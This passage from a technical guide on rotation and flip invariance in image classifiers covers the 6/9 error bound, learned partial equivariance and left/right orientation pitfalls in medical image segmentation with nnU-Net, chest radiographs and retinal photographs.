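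The same calculation works for digits. Suppose all ten digits are equally frequent, and every 6 is the exact half turn of an equally likely 9. Each orbit that contains a 6 also contains a 9, and an invariant classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The 6s and 9s together make up 20% of the pictures, so the error is at least 10%. The other eight digits do not raise this minimum, because a half turn either keeps their label or produces a shape that does not occur.

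The classifier would be 90% accurate overall but would get only half of the 6s and 9s right. The bound also depends on how often each digit occurs. If 6s made up 12% of the pictures and 9s made up 8%, the minimum error would be 8%, and a classifier could reach it by never answering "9". Wang and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation of their theory, because an engineer has to know how often each input occurs before calculating the bound.

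An invariant component that returns a number has a similar limit. Under squared error, its best single answer for an orbit is the average of the right answers, and the unavoidable error is their variance. If a 6 and a 9 are equally likely, the best answer is 7.5, which is wrong by 1.5 every time.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. If an invariant classifier reports 95% confidence on equally frequent 6s and 9s, it is right at most half the time, so its confidence is at least 45 points too high. If it reported 50% instead, it would make as many mistakes, but its operator would know which digits to check. In experiments on real and simulated data, a mismatch between a model's symmetry and the true symmetry could increase calibration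 error.

Extrinsic pairs do not change the bound, but they can still reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with a network whose actions flip from left to right when the scene does. This symmetry is correct for stacking a triangle on a cube but incorrect for sorting, where the robot has to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right even when the scene is mirrored. When a share *c* of the tasks was stacking, the bound limited success to 0.5 + 0.5*c*, and the network's success rate stayed close to that limit. The researchers then shaded the left and right sides of the table different greys, so that the mirror image of a scene never occurred. The bound no longer applied, but the network could distinguish left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of sorting trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

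### Print, handwriting and house numbers

To test the 10% figure, Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that ignores eight transformations (the four quarter turns, each with and without a flip). They trained both kinds on printed digits and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all ten digits and for the six that the transformations can confuse.

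| Digit | Print, ordinary | Print, invariant | Handwriting, ordinary | Handwriting, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 95.5 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 95.0 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 98.0 | 93.7 |
| 7 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |

On printed digits, the invariant network reached 92.5% accuracy, above the theoretical ceiling of 90%, so one of the assumptions behind that ceiling must be slightly off. Wang and colleagues suspect that in some fonts a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6. The network still does much worse on those two digits, averaging about 70% accuracy.

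On handwritten digits, the invariant network lost only about four points on the 6 and less than two on the 9. Its largest loss, almost seven points, was on the 2, because a vertical flip makes a 2 look like a 5. A quarter turn followed by a flip has a similar effect on 4 and 7. A team that checked only 6 and 9 would have missed the worst case. It would also have lost accuracy to flip invariance, which it may not need, since rotation alone does not turn a 2 into a 5.

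Researchers disagree about how to describe turning a handwritten 6 upside down. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that merely look alike, because classifiers can tell them apart with high accuracy. They say MNIST shows distributional symmetry breaking, meaning that some orientations of a picture are more likely than others. They contrast this with functional symmetry breaking, in which the right answer doesn't change as the symmetry predicts. On this view an upside-down 6 is a rare picture of a 6, so the half turn is extrinsic. Wang and colleagues count it as incorrect, although Robin Walters co-wrote both papers. The accuracies in the table mostly support the view that the shapes differ. The remaining loss of accuracy suggests that some people's 6s do become 9s, or come close enough for the network to misclassify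 them.

The confusion is much clearer with house numbers. Esteves (2020), in *Learning Equivariant Representations*, reports that the sixes and nines in Street View House Numbers, a set of digits cropped from street photographs, are usually indistinguishable once rotated, unlike handwritten ones. Esteves tested a network that finds the centre of a digit and converts the picture to polar coordinates, in which a rotation becomes a shift. Its error on digits turned by random angles was 7.90%, and it fell to 3.96% when he removed the sixes and nines. On upright digits, removing them made almost no difference (2.82% and 2.85%). An ordinary 32-layer network showed the same pattern, with its error on rotated digits falling from 9.83% to 5.39%.

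The ordinary network also did worse because Esteves kept the original labels when he turned the pictures, so a turned six and an upright nine could look nearly the same but have different labels. The evidence that the shapes coincide is indirect, since it comes from error rates and not from asking people to read the digits. *Polar Transformer Networks* (2017), the paper behind that chapter of his thesis, already contained the remark about sixes and nines, and *CyCNN* (2020) repeats it. The shapes probably coincide because many house numbers are manufactured numerals, and a shop can sell the same piece of metal as a 6 or a 9.

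Requiring a digit classifier to ignore half turns is thus wrong for both kinds of digits, but it fails for most sixes and nines on house fronts and for far fewer in handwriting. An engineer has to decide whether a rotation preserves the label for pictures from a particular source, because the answer is not the same for all digits.

### Small turns add up

Limiting each turn to 60° does not solve the problem, because turns add up. A digit turned by 20° and then by another 50° ends up at 70°, beyond the limit, though each turn is within it. If no turn of up to 60° may change the answer, then a 6 must keep its label after three turns of 60°, which make it a 9.

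Let *r* be a turn of 10°, and suppose the component satisfies *f*(*r*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*, whatever its current angle. Then it gives the same answer at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on, and after 18 steps it has to give a 9 the same answer as a 6. Any component that can tell the two apart must therefore violate the equation at some angle along the way. A smaller turn takes more steps but leads to the same result.

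A group is a set of transformations that includes the transformation that changes nothing, the inverse of every member, and the result of carrying out any two members in succession. All rotations form a group, and so do the rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The rotations of up to 60° do not, because two of them can add up to 120°. A symmetry in the strict sense is invariance to a group, so invariance to a limited range of rotations is not a symmetry. An architecture that is exactly invariant to every small turn is invariant to the full circle, because small turns add up to larger ones.

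Allowing the output to change a little makes a limited range of rotations possible. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, consider the set of all transformations that change a function's output by no more than a tolerance *ε*. This set is a group when *ε* is zero, but usually not when *ε* is greater than zero, because errors add up. Two transformations that each change the output by up to *ε* can together change it by up to 2*ε*. For example, if a turn of 10° may lower a confidence score by 0.1, two such turns may lower it by 0.2.

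Engineers can avoid the problem by measuring every change from a fixed starting point. For digits, that is the upright position. Let *x*₀ be an upright digit and *r*_θ a rotation by the angle θ. The requirement is

*f*(*r*_θ(*x*₀)) = *f*(*x*₀) for every θ from −60° to 60°.

A requirement that covers only small rotations from a reference image does not cover a digit at 70°, however many small turns brought it there. The car-park camera needs the same precaution. Its requirement allowed darkening by a factor between 0.4 and 1, but halving a frame's brightness twice leaves a quarter of the original, which is below that range. The requirement therefore has to name the reference frame, such as one recorded in full daylight.

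Testers need to know how far each test image is already rotated. If scanned forms arrive with a skew of up to 15°, a tester who rotates them by 60° produces digits at up to 75° and will report failures that the requirement does not cover. Developers can make the same mistake when they add rotated copies to the training data, and so teach the network answers for angles that nobody approved.

A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9. If both digits could be rotated by more than 90° in either direction, some rotated 6s would look the same as rotated 9s, and the component would have to give the same picture two different labels. In general, the limit cannot exceed half the smallest rotation that turns one shape into another with a different label. For road signs whose arrows point in directions 90° apart, the limit is at most 45°, and adding a sign with a diagonal arrow reduces it to 22.5°.

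A sensible limit is lower than the geometric one, because a 6 rotated by 85° is almost on its side and a reader could just as easily take it for a 9 rotated the other way. If both digits have a limit of 60°, pictures between 60° and 120° fall in neither range. The team can leave the output for those pictures unspecified or require the component to reject them.

### Networks that learn the range

Several researchers have tried to let training determine the range. Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, started from a rotation-equivariant network. An ordinary convolutional network slides small filters that each respond to a particular pattern across a picture. A rotation-equivariant network also applies each filter at many angles, so its responses have an extra axis for the angle. When the picture turns, the responses move along that axis, and a final step combines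 all the angles to give an answer that does not depend on the rotation.

Romero and Lohit keep only the responses at angles between −θ and θ. When the picture turns, some responses leave this interval and others enter it, so the output changes, and it changes more for larger turns and narrower intervals. Each layer has its own θ, which training adjusts along with the filters. Romero and Lohit wanted separate intervals because the edges in a photograph of a face can have any direction, but the face itself is seldom upside down. They note that the resulting partial equivariance is only approximate because their interval is generally not a group.

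The main demonstration used MNIST6-180, which contains only the 6s from MNIST, rotated to angles around the full circle. A picture was labelled "6" if it was rotated by up to 90° either way and "9" otherwise. The fully equivariant network got 50% right, the best that the orbit bound allows, because half the pictures in each orbit are labelled "6" and half "9". The partially equivariant network got 100%, and its answer switched from "6" to "9" near 90°. It also got 100% on a version where it had to tell mirrored digits from originals, while a network that ignored mirroring got 50%.

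The method also helped on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and dogs, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.1% when the networks used 16 angles. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 51.6% to 57.3%. On digits rotated by any angle but keeping their original labels, the partial and fully equivariant networks both reached 99.2%.

A network with one interval per layer applies it to every picture, so it cannot allow a wider range of rotations for a 7 than for a 6. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that sets the interval for each picture from the previous layer's features. A penalty during training pulls the interval towards the full circle, so it narrows only where a wide one would cause mistakes. Kim and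 colleagues tested this on 6s, 7s and half-turned copies of both, labelling the turned 6s "9" and the turned 7s "7". The trained network kept the answer "6" for turns of up to about 90° either way and "7" for the full circle.

They also applied the idea to colour, with photographs of 102 kinds of flowers. A Barberton daisy looks like an osteospermum if its hue shifts towards purple, and like a sunflower if it shifts towards yellow. The network was confident about the daisy almost only at its original colour, but it recognised a snapdragon at any hue by its unusual shape. With three hue steps, the network's accuracy was 69.4%, against 68.0% for a comparable network with a fixed colour symmetry. With six steps, it was 69.3% against 65.0%. On CIFAR-10 the method hardly improved on Romero and Lohit's, probably because the photographs in that dataset differ little in how far they can be rotated.

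### What a learned range is evidence of

On MNIST6-180, the network learned the ±90° rule that Romero and Lohit had used to label the pictures. The experiment shows that their method can recover such a rule, as intended, but not how people read tilted digits. The dataset contained no real 9s, and its labels changed abruptly between 89° and 91°, where the pictures hardly differ. Kim and colleagues describe their dataset as upright digits and copies turned by 180°. If so, no label determined where the answer for a 6 should switch, and their network placed the boundary halfway.

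A learned range can be too narrow because the training pictures lack variety. Kim and colleagues point out that turning a CIFAR-10 photograph to any angle does not change its class. But all the training and test photographs are upright, and networks with a limited range did at least as well on them as those with the full range. A team that based its requirement on the limited range would leave out upside-down aeroplanes, which matter if the camera is on a drone.

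A narrower range of rotations can improve accuracy even when rotation doesn't change the right answer. Lawrence and colleagues proved for a simple linear model that augmentation can increase the error even when the true labels are invariant. This can happen when a feature that depends on orientation is strongly correlated with one that matters for the answer. They also propose a test for preferred orientations in a dataset. Some preferred orientations are pure convention. For example, the software that stores a crystal structure may always align it the same way, and a network trained on those files could learn a narrow range that reflects the file format.

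The range of rotations can also come out too wide. If a dataset contained 6s and 7s but no 9s, a network could recognise a 6 at any angle without making a mistake, and the penalty used by Kim and colleagues would favour the full circle. The network could then misclassify a 9 as a 6 when in operation.

Each θ describes a single layer, so even an accurate value doesn't give the angle that the whole component tolerates. Romero and Lohit found that their networks often narrowed the interval halfway through and returned to the full circle in later layers. To see how the whole component responds, engineers have to rotate test pictures step by step and record the answers, as Romero and Lohit did for the 6.

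The learned range is still useful for finding problems in the training data or the requirement. If the requirement allows 60° and the network has learned 20°, the training set may contain too few tilted digits, or it may contain two labels whose shapes are only about 40° apart. Someone who knows the domain has to look at the images to find out which. The team then collects more data in the first case or lowers the limit in the second.

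## When does orientation matter in a medical image?

Rotating or flipping a medical image can make it look like an image of something else. After a half turn, a photograph of the back of a right eye looks much like one of a left eye. After a left-right flip, an X-ray of an ordinary chest looks like that of a rare patient whose heart is on the right. Whether a component should ignore such a change depends on the anatomy, how the equipment takes the picture and the question asked.

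Rotations and flips need separate treatment. Patients can lie on their side or tilt their head, so any scan may show a rotated body. But no movement turns a body into its mirror image, so a three-dimensional scan of an ordinary body is mirrored only if a person or program has mishandled the file. A two-dimensional image can be mirrored without such an error, because it can be viewed from either side. For example, a single slice of a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, shows the liver on the left when viewed from the patient's feet and on the right when viewed from the head.

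| Image | Question | Left-right flip | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slide | Is there a tumour? | Same answer | Same answer at any angle |
| Retinal photograph | Is there diabetic damage? | Same answer | Same answer |
| Retinal photograph | Is it a left or a right eye? | Answer swaps | Same answer, but a half turn makes one eye resemble the other |
| Chest radiograph | Has a lung collapsed? | Same answer | Same answer |
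| Chest radiograph | Which lung? | Answer swaps | Same answer |
| Heart ultrasound | Where is the left ventricle? | Mask flips, name stays | Mask turns, name stays |
| Abdominal CT | Where are the kidneys? | Mask flips | Mask turns |
| Abdominal CT | Which kidney is the left one? | Mask flips, names swap | Mask turns, names stay |

### Tissue slides

Pathologists examine tissue as thin stained slices on glass. A slice has no natural top, and a technician can lay it down with either face up, so any rotation or mirror image can occur and none of them changes the diagnosis. Romero and Lohit, whose networks learn how much rotation to allow, call equivariance to rotations in the plane desirable for medical images in general, a claim that fits tissue slides better than other medical images.

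Engineers who test a component on rotated images have to allow for blur added by the software. A quarter turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel, but a 30° turn makes the software blend neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail such as the texture of a cell nucleus. If a component changes its answer after 30° but not after 90°, the cause may be this blur, which turning the slide under the microscope would not produce.

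### Retinal photographs

The optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, determine the orientation of a retinal photograph. The fovea lies on the temple side of the disc, so in a standard photograph the disc is to the left of the fovea in a left eye and to the right in a right eye.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, trained networks to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which eye doctors cannot do by looking. Whether the photograph shows a left or right eye has no bearing on sex, so for one network they flipped every right eye to look like a left one, and they trained another without the flip. They used 4,746 photographs from two collections. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random man's photograph above a random woman's, where 0.5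 is chance. The flip raised the AUC from 0.645 to 0.676 on 480 test photographs from one collection and from 0.760 to 0.785 on 240 from the other.

The evidence that the flip produces a real gain is weak. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (for the first collection, 0.597 to 0.693 without the flip and 0.629 to 0.724 with it). Both comparisons also come from the same two networks, so a lucky random seed could explain the improvement on both collections.

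Whether an eye was left or right did matter elsewhere in the study, when Delavari and colleagues measured how much of each quadrant of the retina the blood vessels cover. Doctors call the quadrants towards the temple temporal and those towards the nose nasal, so the upper left of the picture is temporal in a right eye and nasal in a left eye. A single formula based on picture position would have mixed temporal quadrants with nasal ones, so the researchers wrote separate formulas for left and right eyes. In 400 further photographs, half of them of right eyes, the vessels covered slightly more of the upper temporal quadrant in men than in women (*p* = 0.048).

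Half turns occur in practice because some examiners photograph the retina through a handheld lens that flips the image both vertically and horizontally. A program that tells left eyes from right by the position of the optic disc would then mistake one for the other. The fovea usually lies slightly below the centre of the disc, so a fovea that appears above it can reveal the turn. Rotating each picture until the two are level, as Delavari and colleagues did before measuring the vessels, removes that clue.

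### Chest radiographs

A radiologist views a chest X-ray as if facing the patient, so the patient's left side, toward which the heart points, appears on the right of the image. A component that only moves urgent cases to the front of the queue can ignore a left-right flip, because a collapsed lung is urgent on either side. A component that reports which lung has collapsed cannot ignore the flip, because a doctor may use the report to decide where to insert a chest tube. If one network does both jobs, each output needs its own requirement: when the image is flipped, the urgency score should stay the same and the reported side should switch.

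The correct label for a flipped radiograph depends on why it was flipped. If a developer flips it to get an extra training picture, the result represents a new patient, so "left" has to become "right" in the label and in any paired report. If a program flips the file by mistake, the patient's collapsed lung is still on the left, although the picture shows it on the right. A component that receives only the picture cannot be correct in both cases unless something in the picture reveals the mistake.

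You can usually tell whether a chest X-ray has been flipped left to right from the position of the heart, the arch of the aorta and the air bubble in the stomach. These landmarks are useful to a network because they are nearly always in the same place. *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (Shrestha, Amgain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 74 papers, describes LIMITR, a chest X-ray system that gives its network the position of each image region on the assumption that medical images share a consistent layout. Flipping half of the training images would make those positions less informative, even for questions whose answers don't change under a flip.

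### Ultrasound

An ultrasound scanner sends sound into the body from a probe and draws the echoes, often as a fan with the probe at its tip. The sound weakens with depth, and a gallstone or bone blocks it, leaving a dark shadow on the side away from the probe. Rotating the picture by 20° turns the fan, the tissue and the shadow together. Tilting the probe by 20° turns the tissue within the fan, but the shadow still points away from the probe. A rotated picture is therefore a poor substitute for one recorded with a tilted probe.

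A left-right flip has a firmer physical basis, because a sonographer who turns the probe half a turn about its own axis records the same plane of the body in reverse. The anatomy hasn't changed, so the left ventricle should keep its label, although it now appears where the network usually finds the right ventricle.

The effect of an augmentation in training also depends on the task. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (Tupper and Gagné, 2025) compared augmentations on 14 tasks from ten public datasets. The effect of a single augmentation varied substantially between heart and liver scans and between classification and segmentation, and sometimes between similar tasks on the same dataset. One dataset contains heart scans of 500 patients, with labels for the quality of each scan (poor, medium or good) and outlines of the left ventricle, the heart muscle and the left atrium.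 Flips could plausibly affect quality classification and segmentation differently on this dataset, because flipping a scan doesn't change its quality, whereas a network that outlines the left chambers can use their usual position in the image.

Tupper and Gagné also found that 85 of 165 earlier studies on these datasets used no augmentation. Flips and rotations were among the most popular choices in the rest, and researchers tended to pick changes that could plausibly occur in a clinic. Yet TrivialAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations from a large general-purpose set, worked well with little tuning, although some of its images look like nothing a scanner would produce. This result is a good reason to train with such images, but it isn't evidence that the right answer stays the same, so a team cannot cite it to justify an invariance requirement.

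### Scans that name left and right organs

A segmentation network for three-dimensional scans assigns every voxel (a 3D pixel) to a structure or to the background. Many teams train theirs with nnU-Net, a program that configures the network to suit the dataset. By default, nnU-Net randomly mirrors training scans along all three axes. It also mirrors the masks that outline the structures, so they still match the scan, but it doesn't change the structures' labels. After a left-right flip, a left kidney appears on the right but keeps the label "left kidney".

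If the lower jaw is perfectly symmetric and the program flips half of the scans left to right without swapping the labels, a network cannot tell the jaw's two nerve canals apart. A canal on the right side of the picture is equally likely to be an unflipped left canal, labelled "left", or a flipped right canal, labelled "right", and the two pictures are identical. The best the network can do is give each label a probability of one half. If it labels both canals "left", it marks twice the true volume as left canal and nothing as right canal.

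The usual measure of such errors is the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their volumes. If each canal has volume *V* and the network labels both "left", the left canal scores 2*V*/(2*V* + *V*) = 0.67 and the right canal scores 0. In *Output of anatomical model which is : Segmentation of Left Hipbone*, a post on a forum for imaging competitions, shirshak.acharya (2024) describes the same pattern in a network trained with nnU-Net. The network segmented the sacrum (the bone between the hips) correctly but labeled both hip bones "left". The poster does not mention changing the default mirroring.

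Swapping the left and right labels when flipping the image removes the conflict, because a canal on the right of the picture then always has the label "left". Without the swap, a network has to rely on other cues. In the abdomen, it can learn that the "right" kidney is the one on the liver's side, which is also true in mirrored scans. Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues, whose team develops nnU-Net, argue in *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation* (2024) that mirroring usually does no harm for this reason. They found too few such cues in jaw scans, so they turned off left-right mirroring for a competition on 480 of them. *Segmenting Maxillofacial Structures in CBCT Volumes* (Bolelli, 2025) describes the data, which have 42 classes, including left and right nerve canals and sinuses.

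On the 63 scans with a full view of the jaw, the change raised the mean Dice score from 0.745 to 0.908 and reduced a measure of the distance between the predicted and true surfaces from 25.0 to 9.8. On all 480 scans, the Dice score rose from 0.821 to 0.861. If that is a plain average over scans, the other 417, where the edge of the image cuts off some teeth, gained only about 0.02. The figures come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the team trained on four fifths of the scans and tested on the rest, five times over. The full-view gain of 0.163 is far larger than the effect of an ordinary adjustment, training for 50% longer, which changed that score by only 0.002. The final system won the competition.

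Isensee and colleagues also tried switching off mirroring along every axis. With the same training time and patch size, the full-view score was 0.894, versus 0.910 with only left-right mirroring switched off. The extra variety from mirroring along the other axes seems to help, even though a jaw scan is never upside down, and a network can still tell an upper tooth from a lower one by the surrounding bone. Rokuss, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *AortaSeg24*, also switched off only left-right mirroring for scans of the aorta.

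Other teams have dropped mirroring where cues are more plentiful. *TotalSegmentator* (2022), a tool that finds 104 structures in CT scans, was trained without it because the model otherwise could not properly distinguish left structures from right ones. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for a version that finds 80 structures in magnetic resonance scans, but does not quantify the effect. *VIBESegmentator* (2024) dropped mirroring after other papers reported the problem, and *Role of Image Acquisition and Patient Phenotype Variations in Automatic Segmentation Model* (2023) dropped it to tell the left kidney from the right.

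*Extending nnU-Net is all you need* (Isensee, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022), by the team behind nnU-Net, reports that parts of the left kidney were labelled as right and the reverse. The team merged both kidneys into one class, found the connected regions and named each by its position in the scan. Together with filters that removed stray fragments, this raised the Dice score on CT scans from 95.4 to 96.3 out of 100 for the left kidney and from 96.5 to 96.8 for the right. Confusion therefore lowered the kidney scores by less than one point, compared with 16 in the jaw, which supports the claim that surrounding organs help prevent it.

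The network may have confused the left and right kidneys because it processes only part of a scan at a time. One of the team's configurations cut scans into blocks about 19 centimetres on each side, narrower than an adult's abdomen. A block can therefore contain a kidney but too little of the liver to show which side the kidney is on.

A single project can need flips for one body part and not for another. *GUMP-Net* (2026) trained on pelvic images without flips, because the left and right hips are almost symmetric and flips might confuse the network. It did flip ankle images, to balance the numbers of left and right legs. It used small random rotations for both, up to 10° for the pelvis and 15° for the ankle.

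### Confusion that remains without mirroring

Switching off mirroring does not always stop a network from confusing left and right. *Question on left–right ambiguity in nnU-Net for small symmetric structures (pituitary region)*, posted by mubeeyax on nnU-Net's GitHub page, describes a network applied to scans of tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. The network kept confusing the left and right carotid arteries and the veins beside them, even with mirroring off in training and no averaging over altered copies of the scan at prediction time. Colleagues working on larger structures had told mubeeyax that switching off mirroring was enough.

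The user guessed that the confusion arose because the network works on small regions, and a region that shows only a short piece of artery may not reveal which side it is on. Adding an input channel with each voxel's left-right position as a number removed the confusion almost entirely. This is one user's account, without figures, but the explanation fits how these networks work, since an ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere and so has no direct access to position.

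The extra channel can also fail in two ways. If a file arrives mirrored, the coordinates are mirrored too, and the network names every artery wrongly. If the coordinates run from one edge of the picture to the other and a scan covers only one side of the body, they no longer mark the midline. Naming the kidneys by position can fail in the same two ways.

### Four ways to handle orientation

Requiring invariance to left-right mirroring suits questions that don't mention a side. *Multi Scale Supervised 3D U-Net for Kidney and Tumor Segmentation* (2019) combined predictions from each scan and its mirrored copy, which is safe when the only classes are "kidney" and "tumour". Leaving out flips can also be reasonable. *Using Synthetic Images to Augment Small Medical Image Datasets* (2025) used left-right flips for brain tumours but not for the kidneys, the spleen or the left atrium of the heart.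 A mirrored kidney is still a kidney, but mirroring the whole abdomen puts the liver on the left, which hardly ever occurs in patients.

When a scan of paired organs is flipped, the "left" and "right" labels should swap, as they do for mirrored road signs, and the mask should flip too: *f*(*m*(*x*)) = *σ*(*m*(*f*(*x*))), where *f* is the network, *m* is the flip and *σ* swaps "left" and "right" in the names. Testers can check this without a radiologist by flipping a scan, running the network, undoing the flip, swapping the names back and comparing the result with the prediction for the original scan. Developers have to supply the list of paired names.

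A network whose output must flip when its input flips can still compare the two sides of the body. *Exploiting bilateral symmetry in brain lesion segmentation* (2019) computes *S*(*x*) = *I*(*x*) − *I*(*T*(*x*)), where *I* is the brightness at a point and *T* takes the point to its counterpart on the other side of the brain. A lesion on one side stands out in *S*. Flipping the brain changes the difference to *I*(*T*(*x*)) − *I*(*x*), which equals *S*(*T*(*x*)), so the difference image flips along with the brain.

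One option is to canonicalise the images by mirroring those from one side of the body to match the other. Delavari and colleagues did this with right eyes. *BertsWin* (2025) did it with joint scans, mirroring every left joint so that the network trained only on right-sided anatomy. The network then has fewer patterns to learn, but the method depends on someone knowing the side. The paper treats an artificially mirrored right joint as outside the training distribution, and a joint with the wrong side on its record would reach the network in that state.

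A component can **reject inputs of unknown orientation**, passing a file to a person if the record of its orientation is missing or contradicts the picture. This is the only one of the four options that does not force an answer when nobody knows which side is which. Staff have to spend time on each rejected file, and people soon stop using a component that rejects too many.

### What orientation metadata can guarantee

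Canonicalisation and rejection both rely on metadata, the information a file holds about the image. DICOM, the standard format for hospital scanners, records the direction of a three-dimensional scan's rows and columns relative to the patient's body. Software can use this to rearrange all scans so that, for example, the first axis always runs from the patient's right to left. Without that step, two correct files of the same patient can contain arrays that mirror each other, and the network receives only the arrays.

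The metadata depend on what the operator enters. If a patient goes into the scanner head first and the operator enters "feet first", the recorded head-foot and left-right directions are both reversed. Anyone who looks at the image will notice, because the skull is at the end labeled as the feet. A mirrored array is harder to notice, especially in a limb or a jaw.

Orientation can also get lost between programs. 3D Slicer is a program for viewing and segmenting scans. In a thread on its forum, *Wrong positionning of segments exported to files*, a user reported that exported lesion outlines lined up with the scan in 3D Slicer but had the wrong orientation in other software, so the user could not train a network on them. Someone who replied suspected that the scan's axes formed a left-handed coordinate system, the mirror image of the usual one. Viewers cannot reliably check orientation on screen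 unless they know the display convention. According to another thread, *Flipped volume on 3D view but correct on red/green/yellow*, 3D Slicer shows the patient's left on the right by default, but users can change this.

Anatomical labels can be wrong even when the image files are correct. In *Right and Left Kidney labels should be Left and Right*, djc0105 (2022) noticed that the information page of a segmentation competition swapped the left and right kidneys but labelled the adrenal glands correctly. The position of the liver, which lies on the right, revealed the mistake. If the training and test labels shared such a mistake, a network could score well on the test and still mislabel every kidney in a clinic.

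The best evidence of a chest radiograph's orientation is often the lead letter, L or R, that the radiographer places beside the patient and that shows up in the image. In a mirrored file, the letter is backwards. This check fails if someone crops the letter out or uses software to add it later on the wrong side.

The L or R marker matters most for people with *situs inversus*, an estimated one in 10,000, whose heart, liver and other organs are on the opposite side from usual. Their radiographs look like mirrored files of ordinary patients, and a reader cannot tell the two apart from the organs alone. Suppose that one file in 1,000 arrives mirrored. Ten million radiographs would then include about 10,000 mirrored files and 1,000 genuine cases. A program that flipped every such picture would be right about ten times in eleven, but wrong for practically everyone with the condition. Having a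 person check all of these pictures instead would add about one check for every 900 radiographs.

If developers train a CT network on mirrored scans without swapping the left and right labels, it could learn to call the kidney on the liver's side "right". It would then mislabel the left kidney of a patient with *situs inversus*, whose organs are mirrored. Swapping the labels avoids this, because a mirrored ordinary scan with swapped labels closely resembles a correctly labelled scan of such a patient. It does not cover people whose heart alone is on the right, since no flip of an ordinary scan moves the heart to the other side and leaves the liver in place. For these patients, developers would need real scans, or a rule that sends a scan to a radiologist when the heart and liver are on the same side.

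## How large a change should the component tolerate?

There is a natural limit to how far a 6 can be rotated, because past a quarter turn it is closer to an upright 9. Frost on a windscreen hides the road gradually, with no such limit, so an engineer has to specify how much frost the component must tolerate. Hu and colleagues set the limit at the point where people start to fail too. Engineers can also base it on physics or on recordings of the system in use.

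### Measuring how much a picture has changed

The simplest way to state a range is in the software's own settings, such as "brightness up to +50". But the same setting can have opposite effects on two pictures. Brightening a dark photograph makes a car easier to find, while brightening a pale one washes the car out. A limit on how far the pixel values may move, which is common in robustness research, matches poorly what people notice. Hu and colleagues instead measure the loss of visible quality, which they call visual change. For an original picture *x* and its altered version *x′*, the definition is

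*v*(*x*, *x′*) = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the picture;

*v*(*x*, *x′*) = 1 − VIF(*x*, *x′*) otherwise.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an older score that estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives in the altered one. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and exceeds 1 when the change improves the quality. A second score, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, identifies changes that people cannot see. On the resulting scale of visible change from 0 to 1, a brightened photograph of a car scored 0.507 and a heavily blurred one 0.985. A poster by Hu and colleagues shows a picture with frost at three strengths. At 0.005 the picture looks almost untouched, at 0.71 the frost is still reasonable, and at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the picture's contents.

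VIF suits changes that weaken local detail, add noise, or both, such as blur, frost, compression and shifts of brightness or colour. It does not suit rotation or cropping, so the method gives no limit on how far a road sign may tilt.

### The two requirements as formulas

Let *P* be the distribution of original pictures and *P*_c the distribution of altered pictures whose visual change is at most a limit *L*_c. Let *m* be a measure of how well the component *f* agrees with the label function *f\**, such as accuracy. Correctness-preservation requires

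*m*(*f*, *f\**, *P*_c) ≥ *m*(*f*, *f\**, *P*).

In words, the component must be at least as accurate on the altered pictures as on the originals.

For prediction-preservation, let *s* be the share of picture pairs on which the component gives the same answer before and after the change. Let *Q*_p be the pairs whose visual change is at most a second limit *L*_p, and *Q*_ε the pairs with almost no change. The requirement is

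*s*(*f*, *Q*_p) ≥ *s*(*f*, *Q*_ε).

The baseline comes from the least altered pairs, which in the human experiment were the 5% with the smallest visual change. Comparing each original with itself would give a baseline of 100%, which is too high because even people don't reach it when they see two nearly identical pictures for a fraction of a second.

Neither requirement is sufficient alone. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 original pictures right and 90 of the 100 altered versions right. It meets correctness-preservation even if its ten mistakes fall on different pictures each time, which would mean 20 of its answers changed. A classifier that meets only prediction-preservation may keep its wrong answers and change some of its right ones.

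### Finding the point where people fail

To estimate the two limits, Hu and colleagues recruited their roughly 2,000 participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern between pictures limited further processing in the brain. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The analysis left out people who failed a qualification test or the checks for careless answers.

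For each of the eight transformations from the hazard checklist, the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures from ImageNet and had five people judge every picture, which produced 40,000 answers on altered pictures and 40,000 on originals. They ran a smaller version with four transformations on CIFAR-10.

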